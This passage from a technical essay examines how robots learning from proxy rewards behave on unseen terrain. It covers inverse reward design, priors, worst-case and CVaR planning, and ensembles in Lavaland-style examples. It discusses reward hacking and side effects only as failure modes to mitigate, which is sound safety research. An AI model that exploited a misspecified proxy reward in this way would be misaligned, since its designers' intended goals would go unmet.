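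Each terrain could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 possible reward functions for grass, mud and asphalt. Ellis and colleagues computed a posterior over these, then used entropy to pick a single weight for each terrain. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and here it is scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all four values are equally likely. If the entropy of a terrain's weight is 0.99 or more, the robot uses the lowest value, −2. Otherwise it uses the average.

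They tried two priors. One was uniform, with a small exception described below. The other was a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over proportions that add up to 1, which encoded a preference among terrains known in advance. For comparison, they trained a maximum-entropy method that learns one weight per terrain and has no posterior. The table shows the learned mud weights, the average share of time in mud over five runs per map, and the average path length on map 2.

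| Method | Mud weight | Time in mud, map 1 | Time in mud, map 2 | Time in mud, map 3 | Path length, map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | −0.687 | 0.209 | 0 | 0 | 436 |
| Dirichlet prior | −1.253 | 0.062 | 0 | 0 | 431 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.172 | 0.899 | 267 |

Both Bayesian robots avoided mud completely on maps 2 and 3. On map 2 this made their routes more than 60% longer. On map 3 it did not lengthen the route of the robot with the uniform prior, whose path averaged 455, compared with 465 for the maximum-entropy robot, which spent 90% of its time in mud. On map 1 all three robots drove through some mud, and the lower the mud weight, the less time they spent in it.

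Ellis and colleagues report very small p-values for the difference in mud between the Dirichlet and maximum-entropy robots. But the five runs on each map had the same start and goal, and varied because of imperfect mapping. The tests show that mapping noise did not produce the difference, but they cover only three maps of one village, which is a small sample of the places a robot might go.

The maximum-entropy robot behaved like the literal Rob. It learned a weight of −0.304 for grass, but its weight for mud stayed at the starting value of zero because the training contained no mud. The robot therefore preferred mud to grass. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that a different starting value might have prevented this kind of failure, but they don't consider that a solution to the general problem of uncertain rewards.

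### Where the mud weight comes from

The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the Dirichlet prior. Both are below the threshold of 0.99, so the rule that assigns the lowest weight to uncertain terrain never took effect. The figure of −0.687 is an ordinary posterior average that we can calculate from the prior. Ellis and colleagues instead attribute the low mud weights to high uncertainty about mud.

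The four allowed weights, −2, −1, 0 and 1, average −0.5. The demonstrations contained no mud, so a prior that treated the terrains independently would have left the expected mud weight at −0.5. The remaining −0.187 arises because the prior, otherwise uniform, gives zero probability to reward functions in which all three weights are equal. Ellis and colleagues excluded these functions because they make every route of a given length equally good, so any demonstration looks optimal.

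This exception ties mud to the other terrains. The posterior is virtually certain that asphalt is worth 1. If grass is worth less than 1, mud can still take any of the four values, and its average is −0.5. If grass is also worth 1, mud cannot be, so only −2, −1 and 0 remain, and their average is −1. Writing q for the posterior probability that grass is worth 1, we get

$$E[w_{\text{mud}}] = (1-q)\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + q(-1) = -\frac{1+q}{2}$$

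A value of q = 0.374 gives −0.687. Ellis and colleagues do not report q, but we can check this value against the entropy. With q = 0.374, mud has a probability of about 0.157 of being worth 1 and 0.281 for each of the other three values. The entropy of that distribution is 0.981, exactly the published figure. (This divides by the maximum entropy for four values. The formula printed in the paper divides by the maximum for 64, which would give about 0.33.)

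Before any demonstrations, the average mud weight is −0.5. Once the robot knows that asphalt is worth 1, grass is also worth 1 in three of the 15 remaining combinations, so q, the probability that grass is as good as asphalt, is 0.2. The average mud weight falls as q rises, to −0.6 at this point and to −0.687 after the demonstrations raise q to 0.374. This drop is a side effect of the exception, and it would be the same if the unseen terrain were fresh concrete instead of mud.

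The certainty about asphalt probably also comes partly from the likelihood formula. As printed, the formula has no normalising constant like Z̃(w), so it favours reward functions that assign a high reward to the ground the demonstrator drove on. Asphalt ended up at the top of the allowed range, so an unseen terrain could only be as good or worse.

The exception also kept the cautious rule from applying. Without the exception, mud would have been equally likely to take each of the four values. Its entropy would have been exactly 1, above the threshold of 0.99, so the robot would have valued mud at −2. The exception ruled out one value of mud whenever grass and asphalt were both worth 1, which lowered the entropy to just below the threshold. Ellis and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.95 would have set both mud and grass to −2, leaving the robot with no preference between them.

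The experiment with the uniform prior is thus a case of prior C: the robot avoided mud because the prior's average weight for mud was low. The result is still useful because it shows, in a fairly detailed simulation, that a modest negative weight on unseen terrain can keep a robot out of it. It does not show that the robot avoided mud by responding to its uncertainty. The maximum-entropy method would also have kept a mud weight of −0.687 if training had started there. The −1.253 from the Dirichlet prior reflects the preference that Ellis and colleagues supplied, though the paper omits the parameters needed to derive it.

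### What "uninformative" can mean

Ellis and colleagues call their uniform prior uninformative. The oldest rule for building such a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) presents it as the first rule to try, but also quotes the statisticians Bernardo and Smith, who hold that every prior is informative in some way. In the mud experiment, the rule gives the four listed weights equal probability but does not determine which weights to list. If Ellis and colleagues had replaced −2 with −10, the average weight would have been −2.5 instead of −0.5, and the prior would still have been uniform.

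Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that nobody can define "noninformative" rigorously, but that the general idea is a prior that interferes as little as possible with the information in the data. The word makes sense in this way for asphalt, since Ellis and colleagues started from two quite different priors and ended up virtually certain of the same weight. The data contained no information about mud, so nearly everything in the posterior had to come from the prior.

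When data are weak, a uniform prior can have too much influence. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents really do have more daughters. This prior amounts to a strong claim that the difference could be large, but the proportion of girls at birth hardly varies between populations. A prior that reflects this reduces the estimated difference to 0.007 points.

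Gelman and colleagues also note that a uniform prior depends on how we measure the quantity. Suppose Rob knows that lava carries a penalty between 0.01 and 100. If he spreads his probability evenly over the size of the penalty, the average penalty is 50. If he spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.01 to 0.1 is as likely as 10 to 100, the average is about 11. If the detour carries a penalty of 20, a risk-neutral Rob goes round the lava under the first prior and drives across it under the second. Each prior is uniform on its own scale, and Alice's training map provides no evidence for choosing between them.

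A prior that is indifferent about weights can still favour some behaviours, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out for the usual uniform prior over rewards. Prior A, for example, makes crossing the better route with probability 0.75. To be neutral between the two routes, Rob would need a prior that puts half its probability on lava weights below −0.5. On another map, where the detour lowers the reward by 2, half would have to be below −2.

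With a very wide prior centred on zero, such as one running from −1,000 to 1,000, the probability that crossing is better is almost exactly one half on both maps. But this prior also makes Rob 99.5% sure that a single lava cell is worth more than +5 or less than −5. He is neutral about the route only because he is nearly certain that lava is either far better or far worse than any ground he knows.

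## How does the planning rule turn uncertainty into avoidance?

We can now keep Rob's posterior fixed and change how he plans with it. As we have seen, a risk-neutral Rob ignores how uncertain he is about lava. The reason is that the reward is linear in the weights, so a route's average reward is the same as its reward under the average weights:

$$E\left[w^\top \phi(\xi)\right] = E[w]^\top \phi(\xi)$$

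To avoid lava because he is uncertain about it, Rob needs a rule that also uses the spread of the posterior.

### Two ways to take the worst case

In an appendix to their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two such rules. Both start from a set of weights w₁, …, w_n sampled from the posterior. One scores each route by the lowest total reward that any single sample gives it:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\; \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

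The other takes the minimum separately at each step and adds up the results:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\; \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Suppose Rob has two samples. In the first, ice is worth 0 and lava is worth −1. In the second, these values are reversed. A route over one cell of each is worth −1 under both samples, so the trajectory-wide rule scores it −1. The per-step rule uses the ice value from the second sample and the lava value from the first, so it scores the route −2. If a detour is worth −1.5 under both samples, the per-step agent takes it even though the direct route is worth more under each.

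Despite this excess of caution, the per-step rule was substantially more robust in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of the task before their main experiment, and the choice between these two rules made the largest difference. They suspect the per-step rule did better because Rob has only a small sample from the posterior. The per-step rule needs one bad sample for each kind of terrain, while the trajectory-wide rule needs a single sample that is bad on every kind at once.

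Suppose there are three kinds of unseen terrain and 10 samples, and each sample independently has a 0.25 chance of rating a given kind below −0.5. The probability that some sample rates all three below −0.5 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25^3)^{10} \approx 0.15$$

while the probability that each kind falls below −0.5 in at least one sample is

$$\left(1 - 0.75^{10}\right)^3 \approx 0.84$$

These figures exaggerate how differently Rob drives under the two rules, because under the trajectory-wide rule a sample only has to give the direct route a low total for Rob to avoid it. A sample that is very bad on two terrains and mild on the third may be enough. If the weights are uniform on −1 to 1, the direct route crosses one cell of each terrain, and the detour is worth −1.5, then the trajectory-wide agent takes the detour with probability 0.52 and the per-step agent with probability above 0.99. If the route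 crosses only one unseen terrain and Rob knows all the other weights, the two rules agree.

The per-step rule is also easier to compute because it gives each state a single pessimistic reward, which an ordinary planner can use. The trajectory-wide minimum cannot be split into rewards for individual states, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner using the same kinds of tasks they later used for their main results. Those results therefore show how well inverse reward design works with a planner already selected for avoiding lava in such tasks.

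### More samples make the agent more cautious

For a single lava cell, a detour worth −0.5 and a uniform prior on −1 to 1, the worst-case agent avoids the lava with these probabilities:

| Samples | Probability of avoiding lava |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.997 |

With one sample, the agent is not cautious at all, since it plans for a reward drawn at random. Adding samples changes the quantity being estimated, because the lowest of 20 draws tends to be lower than the lowest of 10. In most statistical calculations, a larger sample only gives a more accurate estimate of the same quantity.

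As Rob draws more samples, the minimum settles near −1 under a uniform prior but keeps falling under a normal prior, which has no lowest value. On average, the lowest of 10 draws from a normal prior is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 below. Drawing more samples would therefore make Rob more cautious even if he had learned nothing new about Alice.

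But small samples miss rare dangers. Rob would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing the earlier 1% danger at least once.

### Rewards need a reference point

Another problem with worst-case planning is that adding a constant to the features of every option can change which option has the best worst case, even though it leaves the ranking under any one reward function unchanged. Planning for the average avoids this problem.

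Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. Here is a version with made-up numbers, in which Rob has two samples from his posterior:

| | Sample A | Sample B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Action 1, measured from action 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Action 2, measured from itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, Rob prefers action 1. If we shift the features so that they are all zero for action 2, its reward becomes zero under every sample, and action 1's reward becomes its advantage over action 2. Sample A still favours action 1 by 3 and sample B still favours action 2 by 1, but Rob now prefers action 2. After the shift, he would choose action 1 only if every sample favoured it. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so it should not affect Rob's choice.

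The remedy is to choose a reference point deliberately. For each sample, we subtract the reward c_i of some reference behaviour before taking the minimum:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\; \min_i \left[\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi) - c_i \,\right]$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices of c_i. One sets the reward of the initial state to zero under every sample, so Rob tends to stay where he is when he is very uncertain about everything else. This makes sense if he starts somewhere safe, but if he started on lava, lava would be the only terrain whose reward he was sure of.

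Another choice is c_i = w_iᵀφ̃, where φ̃ is the average feature counts from training. The score of a route is then w_iᵀ(φ(ξ) − φ̃). If the route has the same mix of terrain as Rob's training routes, φ(ξ) − φ̃ is zero and every sample gives the route the same score. Lava has a count of zero in φ̃, so every lava cell on the route adds its full uncertainty to the score. By default, Rob therefore looks for a route that resembles his training routes.

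The last choice compares a route with all the others:

$$c_i = \log \int_\xi \exp\left(w_i^\top \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi$$

Subtracting this makes the score equal to the log probability of the route under the maximum-entropy model. A route scores well if it compares reasonably with the alternatives under every sample, so Rob is also penalised for missing something good. Suppose he can only cross the lava or take a detour. Crossing is worth −1 under some samples and +1 under others, while the detour is always worth −0.5. Crossing scores −0.97 in its worst case, when lava is bad, and the detour scores −1.70 in its worst case, when lava is good, so Rob crosses. He would take the detour if he used the training counts as his reference and all other weights were known.

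In the Lavaland comparison, the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this happened because the training and test maps were so similar that Rob could usually find a route like those from training, despite the lava. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Rob would have much less to rely on if a test map had no such route.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

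Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, replaces the worst sample with an average over the worst fraction of outcomes. At the 10% level, we rank the possible rewards for a route from worst to best and average the lowest tenth. The designer sets this fraction directly, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more accurate without making the agent more cautious.

The notation for CVaR varies. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to uncertainty about both rewards and the environment's behaviour, and averages the low end of the distribution. It notes that some conventions average the high end because they measure losses instead of rewards.

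The earlier prior puts 90% of its probability on a lava weight of exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly from −1 to 1, so only 5% lies below zero. Half of the worst 10% is therefore negative weights, which average −0.5, and the other half is zeros, so the CVaR is −0.25. The worst 1% contains only weights between −1 and −0.8, so its CVaR is −0.90. If the detour is worth −0.5, Rob crosses the lava when he plans for the worst 10% and avoids it when he plans for the worst 1%. The two routes tie at 5%. All three levels are within the range designers commonly use in risk-sensitive applications.

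An older measure, value at risk, uses only the outcome at the cut-off. For the same prior, its value at the 10% level is zero. If the negative weights were a thousand times larger, it would still be zero, while CVaR would fall from −0.25 to −250. CVaR also avoids a computational difficulty, because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

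In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik combine CVaR with the average:

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\, E\left[\psi(\pi, R)\right] + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\left[\psi(\pi, R)\right]$$

Here π is a policy, which tells the agent what to do in each state, R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and ψ measures how well the policy does under that reward. An α of 0.95 means the worst cases are the worst 5%. With λ = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the example above, an agent with α = 0.99 crosses the lava if λ is above about 0.44.

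Like the trajectory-wide rule, this objective evaluates the policy as a whole, so it does not combine the worst parts of different sampled rewards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik showed that a linear program can solve it exactly for a finite set of samples. Solving the program for a grid of 3,600 cells took about two minutes on a laptop.

### A cautious plan that cuts through red

Experiments in a small grid show how much the reference point matters. The grid had red and white cells with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration followed white cells to the exit. It suggested that white was better than red, but not by how much, and it didn't show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out led through red.

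Brown, Niekum and Petrik drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst 5%. With λ = 0, the version that measures a policy by its total reward took a shortcut through a red cell, while the version that measures it by its reward relative to the demonstrator's avoided red entirely. As λ increased, the second version became more likely to take the shortcut.

It may seem odd that the most cautious setting would choose red. The reason is that some of the sampled rewards made white cells costly too, and red only slightly worse. Under those rewards, a long walk over white is the greater danger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortcut crosses one white and one red cell, while the long route crosses four white cells, as the demonstrator did:

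| | White −1, red −1.2 | White −0.1, red −1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2.2 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Long route | −4 | −0.4 | −4 |
| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | 1.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Long route, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut has the better worst case if routes are judged by total reward. But the long route has no risk relative to the demonstrator, because it does exactly what the demonstrator did. As with the training feature counts in Lavaland, the agent treats familiar behaviour as safe and only departures from it as risky.

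However, red is not quite an unseen feature, because it was present in the demonstrator's world and the demonstrator avoided it. The posterior therefore already favored reward functions that penalize red. Rob has no such evidence about lava from Alice's training map.

### The same posterior with different planners

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) is a closer match. It adapts the same objective to continuous movements and environments whose dynamics the agent does not know. In one experiment, a simulated two-jointed arm had to reach a target on a table. The agent learned its reward from five comparisons between demonstrations, and none of the demonstrations entered a marked region of the table. In the test, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

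The sampled weights for the region ranged from −1 to +1. Javed and colleagues compared a planner that used the posterior average with one that gave most of its weight to the worst 10%. They also trained an agent on the single most likely reward. The table gives average steps per episode, out of 200.

| Planner | Steps in the unseen region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
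| Average of the posterior | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Mostly the worst 10% | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The Lavaland experiment lacked this comparison. The methods in the last two rows infer the posterior in the same way, so the difference in avoidance comes mainly from the planner. The cautious agent also spent slightly more time at the target. The evidence is thin, because each method had only three training runs and the results varied widely between episodes. The average weight for the region was also positive, which may have been an accident of sampling, since the demonstrations contained no information about the region. A slightly negative average might have kept the risk-neutral agent out too.

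Another of their tasks shows that too much caution can make a policy worse. A simulated robot could take a short path through grey terrain that was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. As λ fell, the robot took longer detours around the grey areas. But at λ = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy did worse than the λ = 0.2 policy both on average and in the worst cases. Only the worst-case rewards guide each policy update at λ = 0, and Javed and colleagues attribute the result to this excessive focus on the tail.

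Planning for the tail also requires a posterior whose tail is accurate. In the 2026 grid-world experiment discussed earlier, Bajgar and colleagues scored their policies under the most accurate posterior they had. When they planned with that posterior, switching from the average to the worst 10% raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average score from 112.1 to 107.7. With their faster approximation, the same switch raised the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the average much more, from 106.4 to 89.6.

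### A worst case without a prior

Some recent work plans for the worst case without using a prior at all. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that a known reference policy visits. The agent plans for the worst reward function that meets this condition. After rescaling the rewards, its objective is

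$$\max_\pi\; r\, E_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - E_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

where R̃ is the proxy and χ² measures how far the agent's pattern of visits, μ_π, departs from that of the reference policy, μ_ref. If the reference policy never crosses lava, the correlation places no limit on the reward there. The worst possible reward for lava is then arbitrarily low, and χ² is infinite for any agent that might cross it.

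In theory, this agent never enters unfamiliar states, however long the detour. In practice, it has to estimate how its state visits differ from the reference policy's, and a poor estimate weakens the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method with a similar penalty still visited unfamiliar states because its estimator had too little training. More training greatly reduced those visits.

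Planning against every reward that meets the condition can make an agent too cautious, so Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the rewards to weighted sums of known features. This version did best when the true reward used only those features, but did less well when the evaluation added features that the proxy lacked. It also cannot handle a lava indicator that is always zero under the reference policy, because the solution requires inverting a matrix built from the features in the reference data, and that matrix has no inverse if a feature is always zero.

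Liu and colleagues tested the new methods on tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy, where they had better worst-case scores than the earlier method. However, they left out trajectories that entered states the reference policy had never visited, and separately reported how often such states occurred. The worst-case scores therefore do not measure how the methods would do on lava.

### The pot of gold

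All these rules can keep Rob away from a pot of gold, which is the outcome Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worry about. If nothing in training distinguishes the gold from a hazard and the prior is the same for both, no planning rule can make him approach one and avoid the other.

The rules differ in how they treat possible gains. Bajgar and colleagues demonstrate one that subtracts two standard deviations from the average. In a small grid with one tile of uncertain reward, an agent planning for the average crossed the tile, while an agent using this rule went around it. The expert's demonstration had already narrowed the uncertainty about the tile, so this was not a fully unseen feature. Possible gains raise the standard deviation, so they can lower the score under this rule. Suppose unfamiliar ground has a 99% chance of being worth 0 and a 1% chance of being worth +100. The average is 1 and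 the standard deviation is about 10, so the ground scores roughly −19 and Rob avoids it, although it cannot hurt him. Its CVaR at the 10% level is 0, so an agent using CVaR would cross to save 0.5.

Planning with CVaR can still give up a lot of expected reward. Suppose the ground has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −2, while the detour is worth −0.5. Crossing is worth 8.8 on average, but an agent that plans only for the worst 10% of cases takes the detour and gives up 9.3 in expected reward. If the agent instead gives the average a weight of λ and CVaR a weight of 1 − λ, it crosses for any λ above about 0.14.

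Brown, Niekum and Petrik argue that tolerance for risk should depend on the task. A self-driving car that detects a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes, because a mistake could kill someone. A robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can carry on cleaning, because a mistake would do less harm. Even the car's planner should give some weight to average performance, or the car might never merge onto a busy motorway.

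This is a good reason to let designers adjust the amount of caution, but it does not remove the objection. A single λ applies to everything unfamiliar, so a vacuum cleaner set to ignore strange floor patterns would apply just as little caution to a spill that could ruin its motor. To choose λ well, the designer has to judge how bad the unknown might be, and Alice would have needed the same knowledge to give Rob a good prior.

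## What happens when the reward has no feature for lava?

So far Rob has had a lava indicator, and his uncertainty about its weight could make him cautious. Without the indicator, as in the opening story, any caution has to come from uncertainty about how to value his raw sensor readings.

### Lavaland with raw observations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a second version of Lavaland for this case. Each cell still has a terrain type, but instead of the type, Rob sees 50 measurements drawn from a multivariate Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. Lava has its own distribution, and the training map contains no lava cells.

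Alice wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she forgets that lava might exist. Since Rob can't see terrain types, she has to define the reward on something he can measure. In one condition, she collects 1,000 samples of the three terrains and uses linear regression to find the 50 weights that best predict her intended values from the measurements. In the other, she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and uses her intended values as the weights on the labels. In both conditions, the robots that use inverse reward design infer rewards over the raw measurements and plan for the worst case.

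Both side effects and reward hacking can happen here because Alice fitted her reward to only three terrains. Measurements that vary together on those terrains may stop varying together on lava, as the two sensors' readings did.

With the regression proxy, the results nearly matched those from the version with a lava indicator. The robots that used inverse reward design mostly stayed off the lava, although neither they nor Alice had a feature for it. With the classifier, every robot did much worse, including the literal one.

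Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the literal robot's trouble to the order of the steps. The classifier labels each cell before the reward function assigns it a value, so there is a fair chance that at least one lava cell is labeled "target", which gives the robot a false target to drive to. Suppose a map has 400 cells, 5% of them lava, and each of the 20 lava cells has an independent 10% chance of being labeled "target". The chance that at least one gets that label is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

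The robots with a posterior struggled for a different reason. To infer the true reward, they first work out how Rob would behave in training under Alice's proxy. With the classifier, that behaviour depends on labels, which are a non-linear function of the measurements. Two dirt cells with the same label have the same proxy reward even if their measurements differ, whereas a linear reward on the measurements usually values them slightly differently. The robots therefore have to find a linear reward that roughly reproduces the behaviour, and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. Finding such a reward is much easier with the regression proxy, which is already linear in the measurements.

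### The part of lava that is new

A small example without noise, which is not part of the experiment, shows where the uncertainty comes from. Rob has three measurements per cell. Dirt always reads (1, 0, 0) and the target always reads (0, 1, 0). We take their rewards of 0.1 and 1 as known, which fixes the first two weights. The third measurement is zero on every training cell, so its weight w₃ cancels out of the posterior just as the lava weight did.

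Now consider two kinds of lava:

$$r(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$$

$$r(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 1) = 0.55 + w_3$$

The first kind looks like an even blend of dirt and target. Every reward function in Rob's posterior values it at 0.55, so he is certain of its reward. The second kind has the same blend plus something he has never seen, and he is uncertain of its reward because his uncertainty about w₃ is unchanged from his prior.

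The same split works with any number of measurements. We can write an observation x as the sum of x_∥, which is a combination of observations from training, and x_⊥, which is at right angles to all of them:

$$w^\top x = w^\top x_\parallel + w^\top x_\perp$$

Training can settle the first term but gives Rob no information about the second. If the prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with standard deviation s, the reward of x still has a standard deviation of s‖x_⊥‖ after training has settled the first term completely. Rob's remaining uncertainty about a hazard therefore depends on how much of its appearance familiar terrain does not account for, not on how dangerous it is.

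Suppose the third measurement of lava is h instead of 1. Two routes to the target have the same length, but one crosses a lava cell where the other crosses dirt. Rob draws 10 values of w₃ from a uniform prior on −1 to 1 and takes the dirt route if any of them gives lava a reward below 0.1.

| Third measurement of lava (h) | Chance that Rob takes the dirt route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
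| 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.96 |

The lava could be equally deadly in every row. Below h = 0.45, no weight the prior allows can cancel the 0.55 that lava gets from resembling dirt and target. A risk-neutral Rob would choose the lava in every row, because w₃ averages zero and 0.55 is more than 0.1.

The number of measurements strongly affects how new lava looks to Rob. The average observations of the three training terrains span at most three directions out of 50. If lava's average points in a random direction, about 94% of its squared length lies in the other 47. Lava would then look very new to Rob, which may help explain why the regression condition went so well. With only four or five measurements, a random lava would share much more of its appearance with the training map.

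Now suppose noise makes the third measurement of dirt vary by about 0.1 from cell to cell. If its true weight were −1, some dirt cells would be worth about 0.1 less than others, and Alice would do better with a proxy that steered Rob around them. If her proxy ignores the third measurement, that is some evidence that the weight is small, so Rob becomes a little less cautious about lava.

### Familiar-looking hazards and harmless novelty

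Cautious planning doesn't protect Rob from lava with features (0.5, 0.5, 0). Every sampled reward function gives this lava a value of 0.55, so its worst case equals its average, and Rob prefers it to dirt. Widening the prior on w₃ changes nothing, since w₃ is multiplied by zero.

No linear reward on these measurements can give 0.1 to dirt, 1 to the target and −50 to lava whose measurements are halfway between theirs. Even if Rob learned how bad this lava was, he could only represent it by giving dirt or the target the wrong reward.

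The example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue values, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as a case where their method should fail, has the same structure. In their drawings grass is green, the target is yellow and lava is red. With idealised colours, grass is (0, 1, 0), the target is (1, 1, 0) and lava is (1, 0, 0). Lava is then exactly the target minus grass, so every linear reward that fits Alice's intended values must give it

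$$1 - (-0.2) = 1.2$$

Green is bad and yellow is good, so red must be very good. Rob values lava above the target itself, with no uncertainty.

Rob can just as easily make the opposite error and avoid harmless ground. Suppose a patch of dirt is covered in blue petals and has features (1, 0, 1). Its reward is 0.1 + w₃, which is exactly as uncertain as the reward of lava at (0.5, 0.5, 1). A cautious Rob will often go out of his way to avoid the petals. A change of lighting or a replacement camera could make an entire map this uncertain, leaving him no familiar route to prefer.

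Petals and lava also share a weight in this example, so what Rob learns about one applies to the other. If he crosses the petals and finds them harmless, he concludes that w₃ is zero and becomes certain that lava is worth 0.55. With 50 measurements, the two would probably differ in more than one direction, so what he learned about petals would only partly apply to lava.

### An agent that sees only labels

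In the 2017 experiment, Rob kept his raw measurements even when Alice's proxy used a classifier. Many systems pass on only the classifier's answer. Suppose Rob sees (1, 0, 0) for dirt, (0, 1, 0) for target and (0, 0, 1) for grass, and that training has settled all three weights. The classifier has to give lava one of these labels. Whichever it gives, Rob sees an observation that he has met many times before:

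| Label given to lava | Rob's value for it | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.1 | none |
| Target | 1 | none |
| Grass | −0.2 | none |

The classifier has discarded x_⊥. Inverse reward design would still compute a sensible posterior over the label weights, but that posterior would give a risk-averse planner nothing to avoid.

Passing on the classifier's probabilities does not fix this. They add up to 1, so a cell rated as 50% dirt and 50% target becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same blend as before. Rob is again certain that the cell is worth 0.55, although a person would take the same output to mean that the classifier was uncertain.

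A fourth label for "none of these" would help. It would never appear in training, so it would be an unseen feature with its own weight, as in the version of Lavaland with a lava indicator. But the classifier would need to recognise that lava fits none of its categories, which it could not do in Alice's story.

### Neural networks in place of weights

Many modern reward functions are neural networks, which compute their own features from raw input. Researchers can't write down an exact posterior over such networks, so they usually train several on the same data, called an ensemble, and treat each network as a sample from the posterior. Where the networks disagree about a reward, the agent treats that reward as uncertain. Javed and colleagues, whose planner the previous section described, note that the uncertain parameters can belong to a linear function or a deep network, and that the samples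 can come from inverse reward design.

An ensemble of linear models shows how this can work. Suppose we give each model random starting weights and train it on the noise-free dirt and target cells by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The adjustment to w₃ is always proportional to the third measurement, which is zero in these cells. Each model therefore learns the right values for the first two weights and keeps the w₃ it started with. On lava at (0.5, 0.5, 1), the models disagree by exactly as much as their starting values of w₃ did, so the starting weights act as the prior.

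This also means that ordinary training choices can remove the disagreement. Many training procedures pull all weights towards zero. A strong enough pull would bring every model to w₃ = 0, and the ensemble would then estimate a value of 0.55 with high confidence. Giving all the models the same starting weights would also remove the disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, includes an ensemble method that instead pulls each network towards its own starting weights. In our example, this would preserve the spread in w₃.

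Deep networks are less predictable because training changes the features as well as the weights on them. Two networks that match on all the training data can still differ on lava, or both can extrapolate to it in the same wrong way.

### Learning to ask for help

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested whether an ensemble could make an agent cautious without anyone telling it which situations or actions were safe. They trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards, each with its own starting weights and data order. Their planner repeatedly draws N networks, finds the k that give its current policy the lowest reward, and improves the policy against those. With k = 1 and N = 20, it plans against the most pessimistic of 20 networks, and with k = N it plans for the average. As N grows, the rule approaches CVaR at level k/N.

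In the first task, the agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and earns +1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also choose an eleventh action, "ask for help", which always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, it sees pictures of clothing or letters. The table shows how often it asked for help.

| Pictures | Single network | Worst of 20, all pictures together | Worst of 20, one picture at a time |
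|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | almost never | almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

A single network nearly always guessed a digit when it saw a shoe, because only one of its ten extrapolated rewards had to exceed 0.25.

The last two columns use the same networks and the same level of caution. In the middle column, the planner picks the network that is worst on average over thousands of pictures. A network that gives a low reward for calling one coat a "3" may give a high reward for the next coat, so these differences partly cancel in the average. In the last column, the planner can pick a different worst network for each picture. The per-step rule did better than the trajectory-wide rule in Lavaland for much the same reason.

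The letters for which the cautious agent failed to ask for help were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o", "s", "l" and "z". This failure is the deep-network counterpart of lava at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The networks' outputs agree for a "z" because it looks like a 2.

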